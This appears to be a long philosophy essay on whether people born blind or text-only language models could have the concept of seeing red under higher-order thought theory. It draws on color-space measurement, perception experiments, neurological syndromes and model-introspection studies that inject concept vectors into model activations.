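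A model's behavior gives some evidence of deference, but not much. When GPT-3 was given color names with rotated codes, it followed the new convention about as well as the real one. Chatbots also often accept correction. But a blind speaker accepts it because she thinks that people who see are better placed to know, while a chatbot may accept it because its training favored agreeing with users. A model would give better evidence if it reliably agreed to call red things "blue" for the length of a game, but refused to agree that ripe tomatoes really are blue. It would then be distinguishing what a word means, which speakers can change, from what color tomatoes are, which they can't. In a child, this would be good evidence of an intention to use words as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the model had only predicted what a person with that intention would write.

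Even if a model's words refer, it may not have the concepts they express. Mandelkern and Linzen make no claim about whether the model itself refers to anything, and having a concept requires being able to think with it. The comparison with human borrowers is also limited. Putnam relied on botanists for "elm" but could recognize a tree, and Burge's patient relied on his doctor for "arthritis" but knew for himself what pain was. A woman born blind relies on other people for "red", but she already knows from hearing and touch what it is to perceive something. A text-only model would have to borrow "red", "see" and "experience" together with every other word it could use to understand them.

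## Which concepts must a higher-order thought contain, and does learning new ones change experience?

A woman born blind may have the concept of seeing red, either by working it out from what she knows or by relying on sighted speakers. According to higher-order thought theory, the thought "I am seeing red", which uses this concept, makes a visual state conscious and determines what being in that state is like. Which concepts the thought must contain depends on how it describes the state. Rosenthal holds that it describes the state's mental quality by that quality's place among other qualities.

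### Building a space from the smallest differences

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, starts from the just noticeable difference. Two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person at a given time if she can tell them apart but would take them as the same if they were physically any closer. Her answers vary from trial to trial, so experimenters count two stimuli as different if she indicates a difference on a fixed share of trials, such as half.

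Such differences can be used to build a space of colors. An experimenter shows a person a black card, then lighter ones until she can just tell one from the black. The experimenter repeats this from each new card until they reach white. If each step is about 2.3 units on CIELAB's 100-unit lightness scale, the series takes about 43 steps. Colors also vary in hue and vividness, so adding steps in those directions extends the line of grays into a three-dimensional space, where the distance between two colors is the number of steps between them. The space ends wherever a further change would produce something she cannot perceive.

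Rosenthal turns this map of stimuli into a map of mental qualities by adding the premise that a person could not tell two cards apart if both produced exactly the same mental quality in her. Each stimulus she can distinguish must therefore produce a different quality, and the qualities must be arranged as the stimuli are. The mental quality of seeing a certain red is whatever property of her visual state lets her tell that red from its nearest neighbors. This definition does not mention consciousness, which the theory explains separately.

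Building a color space one step at a time would take far too long, so Rosenthal accepts multidimensional scaling, the method Marmor used with her blind students, as a practical shortcut. But he doesn't want to base the theory on judgments of overall similarity, because it is often unclear what they mean. Most people would agree that orange is more like red than like green, but it is harder to say whether red is more like turquoise or more like forest green.

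The method also separates the senses, because no series of barely noticeable steps leads from a color to a sound, however similar the two are in other ways. So when Locke's blind man compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, he chose something outside the space that scarlet belongs to.

### How a thought can pick out a shade

Rosenthal holds that higher-order thoughts also represent a quality by its relative place in the space. His evidence is that two very similar hues may look the same when people see them one after the other but clearly different side by side. He concludes that people are aware of their color qualities by comparing them. But memory could explain this without higher-order thoughts, since people may have forgotten some detail of the first hue before the second appears.

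William Lycan objected that people experience far more than they have concepts for. Someone choosing paint can tell apart dozens of reds that she cannot name. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that this overlooks comparative concepts such as "lighter than" and "darker than". Someone who has never heard the word "crimson" can still think that she is seeing a red slightly darker than the one on the left, and a little closer to purple. With a few color concepts and a few comparisons, she can describe a great many shades.

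A comparison still needs something to compare with, and it is a higher-order thought only if it is about experiences. "Slightly darker than that one" could just be a thought about two paint samples. Rocco Gennaro's theory faced a similar problem. In 1996 he suggested that animals might have higher-order thoughts of the form "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" refer to experiences of red and green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if an animal has no concept of an experience, it is hard to say what would make such a thought about experiences and not simply about colors. Comparative concepts therefore remove the need for a separate concept for every shade, but a higher-order thought still requires a concept of a sensory state.

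Higher-order thoughts may also have less detail to capture than Lycan's objection assumes. The philosopher Diana Raffman showed people pairs of neighboring color patches. Some pairs were identical, and others differed by less than the participants could consciously notice. The wavelength slowly increased over the series. Whenever participants judged a pair to be the same, they adjusted a disk to match it. Their settings rose more or less steadily with the wavelength, even though they had seen no difference within each pair. Rosenthal concludes that their visual states registered differences they were not aware of. If so, a higher-order thought can be much less detailed than the state it is about.

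Berger and Brown explain in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that, on Rosenthal's theory, a person who thinks "I see red" has a different experience from one who thinks "I see crimson", even if their visual states are the same. Two people looking at the same scarf could therefore experience it differently because one has more color concepts.

### Does the thought have to occur?

Even if higher-order thoughts are coarse, the theory might require too many of them. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to be conscious of trees, roads, cars and hundreds of colors at once. If each needs its own higher-order thought, the person would need hundreds of unconscious thoughts at once, and most would repeat information that the visual states already contain.

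Peter Carruthers tried to solve this with a dispositional version of the theory, on which a perception is conscious if it is available to cause a higher-order thought, whether or not it causes one. He argued that availability matters because what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the mind can do with it. So if a perception of green is available to a system that has the concept of an experience, the perception comes to represent both green and the experience of green.

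Carruthers illustrated this with a device for blind people that converts the picture from a video camera into a pattern of touches on the back or tongue. At first the wearers feel only tickling. After controlling the camera themselves for a while, they begin to experience objects at a distance, such as a ball coming toward them. The touches are the same, but the wearers have learned to use them differently. Carruthers thought that perceptions become conscious in a similar way, when a system for understanding minds learns to treat them as perceptions.

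On this version, people do not need a concept for each shade, or even comparative concepts. The detail comes from the perception, and the only concept they need is that of an experience, or of how things seem. A person born blind presumably has this concept already, from her other senses. But she has no visual perceptions to apply it to, so the theory gives no reason to expect her to have visual experiences, however much she knows about color.

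Weisberg and Rosenthal object that being disposed to see something is not the same as seeing it, so a disposition to become aware of a state does not make anyone aware of it. Most people are probably not conscious of the feeling in their left foot until someone mentions it, though they were already disposed to notice it. A defender could answer with Daniel Dennett's example that people know wild zebras don't wear overcoats, even if they have never thought about it. But that example is about knowledge, and the foot is a better comparison for experience. Weisberg and Rosenthal also doubt that people are conscious of as much detail as they suppose. People may be aware of a grove of trees at the edge of vision as a single mass of green, which would take one thought instead of hundreds. Carruthers has since given up higher-order theories, though he still prefers his version to Rosenthal's.

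Gennaro requires more than Carruthers does. He treats the higher-order thought and the visual state as parts of one conscious state, so both must be present. The thought applies concepts to what the senses supply. On his view, someone with the concepts but no visual state would have no conscious visual experience. Rosenthal's theory does not guarantee this, because it holds that the higher-order thought alone determines what experience is like. So it matters most for Rosenthal's theory whether a person who has never seen could have the concepts that thought contains.

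### Eleven words and the colors between them

If a higher-order thought describes a quality by its place relative to other qualities, people can put the information it needs into words. Rosenthal says it is straightforward to describe a quality to someone who has never had it, by comparing it with others. People born blind and text-only models learn this kind of information about color, but that doesn't settle how much of the color space they learn.

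English has eleven basic color words: black, white, gray, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. They form

11 × 10 / 2 = 55

pairs. Suppose a blind woman knows exactly how similar the two colors in every pair are, which is more than most of Marmor's participants knew about 36 pairs. The colors a standard computer screen can show fill about 830,000 cubic units of CIELAB. If each distinguishable color takes up a cube whose sides are one just noticeable difference long, the number of colors is about

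830,000 / 2.3³ ≈ 68,000

This figure is rough because equal distances in CIELAB do not exactly match equal perceived differences. Published estimates that use smaller steps and a wider range of colors run into the millions. In a grid of 68,000 colors, each color has up to six immediate neighbors, so there are about 200,000 neighboring pairs.

| | Eleven color words | Finest discriminations |
|---|---|---|
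| Colors | 11 | about 68,000 |
| Pairs that define the space | 55 | about 200,000 |
| Steps from red to orange | 1 | about 27 |
| Steps from red to yellow | 2, by way of orange | about 50 |

None of the blind woman's 55 comparisons is among the 200,000. A typical red and a typical orange are about 27 steps apart, while Rosenthal defines each quality by the neighbors a person can barely distinguish from it. She would know how the main regions of the space are arranged, but nothing about the small differences that define the qualities within them.

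This matters less for the thought "I am seeing red" than for thoughts about exact shades. Red is a region containing thousands of shades, and Rosenthal says that how a quality appears to someone usually corresponds to a region rather than a point. Knowing that red lies between purple and orange, and far from green, may be enough to pick out that region. The blind woman can also use comparative concepts, such as a red slightly darker than her friend's scarf, just as a sighted person can.

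Language can also describe much smaller differences than the basic color words do. Many of the 16.7 million hex codes differ by less than people can see. A text-only model that has learned the formula for CIELAB could calculate the distance between two codes and predict whether people could tell them apart. A blind person with a computer could do the same. So language is not limited to the eleven basic color words, although they probably reflect fairly well what people learn from conversation. Models also seem to recover the structure of color unevenly, since GPT-3.5's similarity ratings mostly failed to match people's when compared color by color.

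The sighted person has an advantage because she can compare colors with her own visual experiences. When she thinks "slightly darker than that one", "that one" can refer to a visual state she is in or remembers. The blind woman can only relate a color to other color words, or to objects whose colors someone has told her. Rosenthal's point about description works well for Hume's missing shade of blue, since a man who has seen the neighboring blues has experiences to compare it with. But someone who has never seen any color has no such experiences. She can understand a complete description of the color space, but she could not use it to recognize her own state if she suddenly began to see.

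### Wine and oboes

If higher-order thoughts determine what experience is like, learning new concepts for our experiences should change what those experiences are like. Rosenthal thinks this happens to people who learn about wine or music. Lane and Liang (2008) set out his argument in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation*. To a beginner, a red wine tastes only like red wine. After a tasting course, she notices differences she missed before, and the wine tastes different to her. She has learned new concepts, while her tongue and nose have presumably changed little. Rosenthal infers that new concepts allow new higher-order thoughts, which make her conscious of the finer differences.

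Rosenthal then imagines taking concepts away from a trained listener who hears the sound of an oboe. Without the concept of an oboe, she would hear only a woodwind, and with still fewer concepts, only some sound or other. Without even the concept of sound, she would be aware only of some sensory experience. He concludes that if she had no concept for the experience at all, she would have no conscious experience, although her auditory state would still be there.

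The last step is the weakest. Each earlier step makes the experience less specific, but it does not follow that one more step would remove it. That step might only make the experience even less specific.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a different objection, that the new concepts are not about experiences. "Oaky" describes a wine, and "oboe" describes an instrument or its sound. Learning such concepts may change perception directly, as when someone looking at a tangle of lines suddenly sees a rabbit in it. Rosenthal could reply that any concept of this kind can also enter a higher-order thought, such as "I am tasting something oaky". This is a fair reply, but both sides then predict the same result, because learning "oaky" gives the taster a new way to perceive wine and a new higher-order thought at the same time.

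Experiments on wine experts do not clearly favor concepts over other explanations. In 2002 the sensory scientist Wendy Parr and her colleagues compared 11 wine experts with 11 novices. The experts were no better at detecting a faint odor, but they were better at recognizing odors they had smelled earlier. The participants who were best at naming odors were not the best at recognizing them, though one might expect them to be if better concepts explained the experts' advantage. The researchers concluded that this advantage came from perceptual skill more than from verbal knowledge. This counts somewhat against Rosenthal's account, but a study of 22 people could easily have missed a modest relationship between naming and recognition, and people can have concepts they have no words for.

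People's descriptions of a wine may also not match how it tastes or smells to them. In 2001 Gil Morrot and his colleagues gave 54 wine students in Bordeaux a white wine, and then the same wine colored with an odorless red dye. The students described the smell of the dyed wine in words they normally used for red wine. It may have smelled different to them, as Rosenthal would expect if the color led them to think "I am smelling a red wine". Or perhaps it smelled the same and they merely chose words that fitted what they saw.

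In experiments published in 2002, Emre Özgen and Ian Davies taught people a new boundary between color categories. Afterward, participants were more accurate at telling apart two colors on opposite sides of the boundary than two equally different colors on the same side. But practice at telling colors apart also improved performance, even when people didn't learn a new category. Training may therefore improve discrimination itself, or teach people which differences to attend to.

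A 2007 study by Jonathan Winawer and his colleagues tested a color boundary that Russian speakers already had, between their words for light and dark blue. Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the blues had different names in Russian, while English speakers showed no such advantage. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they had to keep a string of digits in mind, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. This suggests that the words help people while they are making the judgment. Memorizing digits probably did not make the blues look more alike, though the experiment did not test how they looked.

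These color results are hard to use as evidence for Rosenthal's theory because he holds that a state's mental quality determines how well a person can tell things apart, while the higher-order thought determines what the experience is like. On this view, faster or more accurate discrimination is evidence of a change in the visual state or in how people use it, not in their higher-order thoughts. A better test would teach people a concept and look for a change in how they say things look or taste, without a change in what they can tell apart when forced to guess. Even then, a critic could say that people had only learned to describe the same experience differently.

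### Which comes first, the concept or the experience?

If consciously seeing red requires the concept of seeing red, and that concept comes only from consciously seeing red, then neither can come first. Rosenthal and his defenders deny that the concept comes only from conscious experience. Berger and Brown argue that mental qualities require no concepts. A baby must be able to tell a red block from a green one before it can learn anything about blocks, so at least part of the quality space must be inborn. Concepts come later, and children probably learn them by using states with these qualities to find their way around. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal similarly propose that people perceive colors and shapes through mental qualities alone, but also need concepts to perceive something as a dog.

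On this account, a child's visual states at first let her sort red things from green ones without her being aware of those states. She then forms the concept of red, learns that people find things out by looking, and eventually applies both ideas to herself. She consciously sees red *as* red only once she has done this. Before that, she may have been conscious of seeing in some cruder way if she had a cruder concept, such as sensing something. The oboe argument would then describe, in reverse, how experience becomes more specific during childhood.

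The account requires sensory states that have color qualities without being conscious. Rosenthal cites experiments in which another image follows a color so quickly that people say they did not see the color. Asked to guess the color, they are right more than 80 percent of the time. In a 2014 study by Liam Norman and colleagues, a patch that people did not consciously see affected their response to a visible one when the two matched in surface color. Rosenthal argues that a conscious and an unconscious state could match in this way only if both had the same kind of quality.

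In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Byrne finds the evidence for unconscious perception less compelling. He draws on Ian Phillips, who argues that perception is always conscious. People who deny seeing something may see it faintly and be cautious about saying so. A hidden color might also help the brain process the next color without the person perceiving the hidden one. If Phillips is right, unconscious seeing cannot supply the concept.

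Researchers also disagree about whether babies perceive color categories before they have color concepts. Ned Block argues that they do, and that perception can therefore sort colors without concepts. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* argues that his reasoning fails. But the reply to the circularity worry requires only that babies can tell colors apart, which they can do without dividing them into categories such as red and green.

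Someone who defends Rosenthal with this reply can hardly insist that the concept of seeing red comes only from conscious experience, and so has little reason to deny it to people born blind. A child who is not yet aware of her visual states cannot form the concept by attending to what those states are like. She has to form it some other way, perhaps by noticing that she and other people can tell the colors of things they look at, but not in the dark. A blind child can learn the same facts from her family. A sighted child's concept is connected to her own visual states, which may make it more useful to her, but those states need not have been conscious when she acquired it.

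If a child instead acquired the concept and the first conscious experience at the same time, the theory would not need unconscious color qualities, but it would not explain how the child acquires either.

### Are there mental qualities at all?

All of this assumes that seeing red involves a mental quality distinct from the color red. Byrne argues that there are no such qualities, because if there were, "red" would have two meanings, one for tomatoes and another for experiences. Rosenthal holds that the word does have both meanings, but Byrne argues that it has only the ordinary one.

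Rosenthal defends the double meaning of "red" partly by pointing to afterimages. People call them red, but an afterimage reflects no light and so cannot be red in the way a tomato is. Byrne replies that people who describe an afterimage are describing something that seems to be on the wall, not their experience of it. Perhaps nothing is there, in which case nothing is red in a special sense. People can also say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade as a tomato. If "red" meant something different in the two cases, this should sound as odd as saying that a person and a low-carb diet are both healthy. Byrne considers "red experience" a philosophers' idiom, like "red tape", and so no evidence that "red" has a special meaning.

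Byrne is persuasive about the meaning of "red", but less so about mental qualities. He assumes that if people were regularly aware of mental qualities, as higher-order thought theory requires, they would have words for them. But people could describe a visual state by the color it normally enables them to see, using "red" in its ordinary sense, as the phrase "seeing red" seems to do. Rosenthal's argument from discrimination also doesn't depend on what "red" means. When a person tells a red card from an orange one, something about her visual state must differ between the two.

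A further difficulty, which is harder to answer, is that someone looking at a red marble and a green marble is in a visual state that should have both mental red and mental green. Byrne finds it hard to understand how one state could have both if they differ as much as red and green do. Rosenthal thinks there are also mental qualities for location, so he could say the state has mental red in one part of the visual field and mental green in another. But he would then have to explain how the color and location qualities combine, and a separate space for each does not explain this.

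Byrne points out that higher-order thought theory could survive without mental qualities, though he thinks it would lose much of its appeal. If the tomato's red is the only red involved in seeing a tomato, it is simpler to say that the experience is conscious because it makes a person aware of that color, without any thought about the experience. If a defender kept the higher-order thought, it would need to contain only the concepts of red and of seeing, not a third concept for a quality of the visual state. People born blind would then find it easier to have the thought "I am seeing red", since they already use both concepts when they judge what an observer can tell about someone's hair.

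## What would the thought "I am seeing red" do in a mind with no visual states?

A woman born blind may have every concept in the thought "I am seeing red". If she had that thought, there would be no visual state for it to be about. Philosophers call a thought like this an empty higher-order thought, and they have argued about it for decades, mostly with sighted people in mind. Weisberg and Rosenthal distinguish three cases in which a person thinks "I, myself, am seeing red":

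- Accurate: the person is seeing red.
- Inaccurate: the person is seeing green.
- Empty: the person is in no visual state at all.

On Rosenthal's theory, all three cases are like consciously seeing red for the person, because the thought alone determines what the experience is like. The cases differ in what the person can do, because the visual state lets people tell colors apart. Someone in the empty case could not sort red bricks from green ones, however vividly she seemed to see them.

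### The objections

Karen Neander and Joseph Levine pressed one objection to the higher-order thought theory around 2000, according to Lau and Brown's *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*. Suppose a person has a visual state of seeing green but thinks that she is seeing red. If she experiences green, the thought makes no difference to what her experience is like, and if she experiences red, the visual state makes no difference. Either way, one of the theory's two parts seems to have no role. Rosenthal accepts that she experiences red, but argues that the visual state still has a role because it guides what she does, whether or not it is conscious.

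Ned Block's objection, from 2011, concerns the empty case. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In the empty case, the person has a conscious experience just like that of seeing red.
2. A conscious experience must be a state that exists.
3. She is in no visual state, so the conscious state can only be the higher-order thought.
4. She has no further thought about that thought, so she is not aware of being in it.
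5. So a state can be conscious even though its subject is not aware of being in it.

The conclusion contradicts the transitivity principle, the starting point of the whole theory.

### Which state is conscious?

Weisberg and Rosenthal reject step 2. They hold that a conscious state is one that a person seems to herself to be in, and that she can seem to be in a state that does not exist. They borrow a comparison from Harman, that Macbeth is in a sense aware of a dagger although no dagger is there. Berger's *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists* uses Rosenthal's term "notional" for such states.

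The comparison with Macbeth's dagger is limited, because Macbeth has an experience of a dagger even though there is no dagger. In the empty case, the visual state is missing, and most people would call that state the experience itself. Rosenthal can answer that something real remains, because it does seem to the person that she is seeing red, and her thought explains why. But this raises the question of why the thought should not count as the experience.

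Richard Brown holds that there is something it is like to have a higher-order thought, even when the person is unaware of having it. This view doesn't require a nonexistent state to be conscious, but Brown has to give up the claim that people are always aware of a state when there is something it is like to be in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that, on this view, there is something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain but nothing it is like to be in pain. That result is odd, though perhaps no odder than a conscious state that does not exist. Brown and Rosenthal agree that if a blind woman had a suitable thought that she was seeing red, it would be for her as if she were seeing red.

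Other philosophers deny step 1. Rocco Gennaro has argued that the thought might not form without feedback from a visual state. Uriah Kriegel treats the awareness and the rest of the conscious state as parts of one complex, so there is no conscious state if either part is missing. Both views imply what most people would expect about someone born blind. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that even if human brains never produce the thought without a visual state, we can still ask what having such a thought would be like. If the thought explains what experience is like when it is accurate, it ought to have the same effect when the visual state is absent, unless someone can say what else is needed.

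They also explain why the empty case strikes people as impossible. People are normally unaware of their higher-order thoughts, so it seems to them that they can't be wrong about their own states. They also can't check their visual states with another sense, the way someone who doubts her eyes can touch the object.

### Evidence from changes that people miss

Weisberg and Rosenthal's main example of how awareness of one's own states can be wrong comes from the psychologist John Grimes. In 1996 he reported that viewers often missed large changes he made to pictures at the exact moment they moved their eyes. According to Odegaard, Lee and colleagues, in *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades*, viewers missed these changes even when they had looked directly at the changed item both before and after. Suppose a scarf turns from green to red. Weisberg and Rosenthal think a viewer who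 misses the change may still be aware of seeing green while her visual system registers red, so her higher-order thought would be inaccurate.

Nobody replicated the experiment for almost thirty years, until Lee, Sans and colleagues, including Rosenthal, repeated it with new pictures in laboratories in Florida and Hong Kong (*Change detection and saccades*, 2025). The replication provides stronger evidence that people miss such changes, but it is less clear that a person who misses one is wrong about her own visual state. The vision scientist Jan Brascamp describes evidence, from changes that coincide with blinks or brief blanks, that people can remember a scene both before and after a change and still miss it because they fail to compare the two. The viewer may therefore have been accurately aware of seeing a green scarf and then a red one, without ever noticing the difference.

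An experimenter would have to ask viewers what color the scarf is *now* to tell these possibilities apart. Rosenthal's reading predicts that some would answer "green" while other measures showed that their visual systems had registered red. Their thoughts about what they were seeing would be inaccurate but not empty, since they have working eyes and are in some visual state. Weisberg and Rosenthal regard an empty thought as an extreme kind of inaccurate one. They may be right, but even an inaccurate thought about a visual state might require the person to be in one.

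Lau and Brown look for cases in which a higher-order thought comes closer to having no visual state as its target. Their most dramatic example is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations of faces, objects and patterns. These patients are otherwise lucid and know that what they see is not there, so there is little reason to doubt their descriptions. If visual states depend on the primary visual cortex, as Block and others think, the patients have visual experiences without visual states. But that view is disputed, and if other visual areas can support a visual state on their own, the patients' thoughts could still have targets.

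Lau and Brown also cite experiments by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues, who showed people faint striped patterns in places they were attending to and stronger ones in places they were not, so that people did equally well in both. People reported seeing the patterns more often in the unattended places. They may have had the impression of seeing more there, even though their visual signals were no better, or they may have been readier to say yes.

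### People who seem to see or hear without the sense

Lane and Liang accept that experience can occur without a target state, but they argue that such cases count against Rosenthal. In Anton's syndrome, brain damage leaves people blind and unable to recognize that they are blind. When they bump into furniture, they explain that the room is dark or that they forgot their glasses. Some cases may involve only false belief. But patients often also have visual hallucinations, and one patient, in a 1984 case, believed that his sight had returned well enough for him to describe his surroundings.

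Lane and Liang's other main example is even closer to the case of the woman born blind. Among people born deaf who develop schizophrenia, about half report hearing voices, with a particular loudness, pitch and even accent. If the reports are literally true, people can be conscious of hearing without ever having heard anything. But they may not be literally true, because the signs that interpreters translate as "heard" and "voices" may not mean the same to a deaf signer as the words do to a hearing person.

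Lane and Liang object that Rosenthal's most persuasive examples, the wine taster and the oboe, involve a sensory state as well as a thought about it. In their own cases, the thought would have to account for the experience by itself. A theory that uses two components when both are present, and one when the other is missing, can fit any case without predicting it. Rosenthal's partial answer is that the thought determines what the experience is like in every case, including the wine taster's. But he does not explain when a thought will arise without the sensory state it is about, and a prediction about blind or deaf people would require that explanation.

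The deaf patients also raise a problem because they keep hearing voices even though they do not believe that they can hear. Rosenthal explains some dental pain as a mistaken higher-order thought. A frightened patient under anesthetic feels the drill's vibration, thinks he is in pain, and so feels pain. When the dentist explains that the nerve is numb, the patient stops thinking he is in pain, and the pain stops. A defender can say that some spontaneous thoughts resist correction and others do not, but the theory gives no reason to expect the difference.

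### Supposing, lying and seeming to see

A woman born blind can use the words "I am seeing red" without having the thought the theory requires. She can suppose that she is seeing red to work out what would follow, or say it as a lie or as a line in a play. She doesn't affirm it to herself in any of these cases. Berger adds that only some thoughts make a person aware of what they are about. Thinking of a friend as being nearby can make someone aware of the friend, but thinking about Napoleon doesn't make anyone aware of him, because nobody thinks of him as present. Similarly, the blind woman can think about seeing red without thinking of herself as seeing it now.

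She could even affirm the thought "I am seeing red", and be right, without consciously seeing red. Suppose a surgeon stimulates her brain and tells her that she is now in the visual state that red things normally produce in sighted people, and she believes him. She has learned about her state from someone else, like the man who learns from a friend that he is jealous, so according to the theory it remains unconscious. To see red consciously, she would have to affirm that she was seeing red with no sense of having been told it or having worked it out.

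A defender of higher-order thought theory can grant that blind people have the concept of seeing red, even though they do not consciously see red. On the theory, they may lack the experience because the thought "I am seeing red" never comes to them in the right way.

But the explanation has a gap, because Rosenthal lets an unnoticed inference produce the awareness. Suppose the blind woman turns her face to the sun. She associates heat with red, as many blind people do, and comes to think that she is seeing red without noticing any inference. She would probably dismiss the idea at once, but for a moment she would have affirmed it. On Rosenthal's version of the theory, that moment would be like seeing red, but on the stricter versions it would not, because no visual state caused her thought.

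If her thought meant only "I am in the state that red things normally produce in sighted people", it is hard to believe that having it would be anything like a sighted person's experience. Rosenthal could say that a thought must describe the quality by its place among other qualities, and that a rough description would give her a rough experience. A critic will say that no description can give her a visual experience. Nobody has tested this. The nearest thing to evidence is reports by deaf people of hearing voices, which are too hard to interpret to settle the question.

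### A model that writes "I see red"

When a text-only model writes "I see red", the sentence may be a line in a story or an idiom for being angry. Even if the model is answering a question about itself, higher-order thought theory requires more than the sentence. The model must have a thought about itself, and that thought must seem to arise directly.

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova doubts that there is anyone for the thought to be about. A language model can play a character who describes her inner life, but inventing a diary for a character does not make the character real. Zakharova also argues that introspection needs a subject who persists, whereas the replies in one conversation may come from separate computations in different data centers, with nothing like a person's psychological continuity between them.

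This objection is stronger against introspection, which takes time, than against higher-order thought. A person with severe amnesia can see red consciously without remembering the previous minute. Rosenthal's theory requires only that the thought refer to whoever has it at that moment. In a model, though, that could be any of several things, including the trained network, the computation that produces one reply, and the character that the reply describes.

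Zakharova also argues that a model's self-reports differ from a person's in what they are based on. A person who feels pain cannot be right that someone is in pain but wrong about who it is. A model often bases its reports about itself on text that could also support a report about a different model. Its "I see red" would then be more like a remark about a third party that happens to be itself.

The requirement that awareness seem direct does little to exclude a model. It excludes the blind woman's belief in the surgeon because she knows where that belief came from. A system that never tracks where its conclusions come from won't notice that it inferred them, so it would meet the requirement trivially. On Rosenthal's version, whether the model is excluded then depends almost entirely on whether it has thoughts about its own mental states.

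*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that if AI systems can audit their own internal states to explain how they work, their developers are in effect building a higher-order thought mechanism. An audit would matter to the theory, though, only if the audited states were mental and the model were aware of them in the right way. Weisberg and Rosenthal discuss a person who thinks that her liver is processing bilirubin. She is aware of a state of herself, but this does not make her liver conscious.

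### What a model can detect in itself

Researchers can test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states by changing those states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at the AI company Anthropic with its Claude models. To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words:

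**v** = **a**(bread) − average of **a** over other words

Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, while it processed the question and answered, added the pattern to its activity **h** at one layer:

**h**′ = **h** + α · **v**

Here α is the injection strength. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary versions of the models never reported an injected thought. A report counted only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own writing.

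In another experiment, models could repeat a sentence accurately and name an unrelated concept that Lindsey had injected while they read it. A model also seems to keep some record of what it was about to write. When Lindsey inserted a random word into its response, the model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had injected the matching concept beforehand.

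These results suggest that a model might be aware of its active concepts and the word it had planned to produce. Neither is obviously a sensory state. If someone injected the pattern for "red" and the model correctly reported a thought about red, it would have detected something like *thinking* about red. In one of Lindsey's demonstrations, a pattern taken from text in capital letters led the model to report something related to loudness or shouting. There was no sound involved, so a sensory word in the report is not evidence of a sensory state.

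It is also unclear whether the model represents its state as its own. Lindsey lists this as a condition for genuine introspective awareness and says that the experiments do not show it directly. This condition matters most to higher-order thought theory. A model might respond to unusual activity as a smoke detector responds to smoke, without representing anything about itself.

Claude models also take in images, so text-only models are a better comparison with people born blind. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two such models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54 percent of injections and Llama 32 percent, but neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" in three cases out of four, whatever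 the researchers had injected. When they stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right word much less if the injection was in the middle or later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying what it is, and that correct names come mostly from the injection continuing to push the model toward the word.

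*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mechanism that fits this conclusion. In the model Gemma 3 27B, some internal features respond to many different injections and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The model names the concept through largely separate processes in later layers. Before its developers trained it as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one.

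A thought that something is unusual is much less specific than "I am seeing red", which identifies both the kind of state and its quality. On Rosenthal's theory, a model with only the less specific thought could at most be conscious of being in some unusual state, like the listener who has lost the concept of an oboe and even the concept of sound.

Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen, during injections, about experiences it could not have, including whether it was seeing visual images. At one setting, it said 29 percent of the time that it had hands it could feel. It reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same setting, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain all of its detections. But the false claims do show how easily an altered model will report a sensation.

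Rosenthal ties sensory qualities to perceptual discrimination, and a text-only model discriminates only among tokens. It can distinguish the word "red" from the word "rod", but it has never had to distinguish a red surface from an orange one. If its states have sensory qualities at all, they are more likely to be qualities of tokens than of colors. A model that recovers the color circle from text has information about how colors are arranged, but that information does not put it in any of the visual states the circle describes.

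### What follows on each theory of concepts

Whether an empty thought about seeing red could occur in these minds depends on what it takes to have the concept of seeing red:

| What the concept requires | Woman born blind | Text-only model | Could the thought occur without a visual state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | Has it | Has it only if its processing counts as reasoning | Yes, in anyone who can reason about seeing |
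| Correct inference and responses to one's own visual states | Lacks the full concept | Lacks it | Only in someone who has had visual states |
| Carrying information about seeing red | May have it, through what sighted people tell her | May carry the information, which is not enough for a concept | Yes, if its owner can also think with the concept |
| Deference to other speakers | Has it | Has it only if it can intend to use words as others do | Yes, and other speakers settle which state it ascribes |
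| Having had the experience | Lacks it | Lacks it | Only in someone who has seen red, such as a person who later went blind |

Imagine two women born blind who are alike in every internal respect and know little about color. One lives here, and the other lives on a planet where people use "red" for green things. Each suddenly finds herself thinking "I am seeing red". If their color concepts are deferential, meaning that other speakers settle what the words in their thoughts mean, the first woman has thought that she is seeing red and the second that she is seeing green. If the thought alone also determines what experience is like, their experiences differ even though nothing inside them does. Hardly anyone would accept that other people's use of a word could change what someone's experience is like. A defender of Rosenthal's theory should probably say that a deferential concept is enough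 for thinking about seeing red, but that a thought can make someone conscious of seeing red only if she herself can place that quality among others.

If only experience can supply the concept of red, the woman born blind could never think that she was seeing red, so her case poses no problem. But the empty case could still arise for a woman who went blind at thirty, because she would still have the concept and could one day think that she was seeing red.

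## What does aphantasia show about concepts without imagery?

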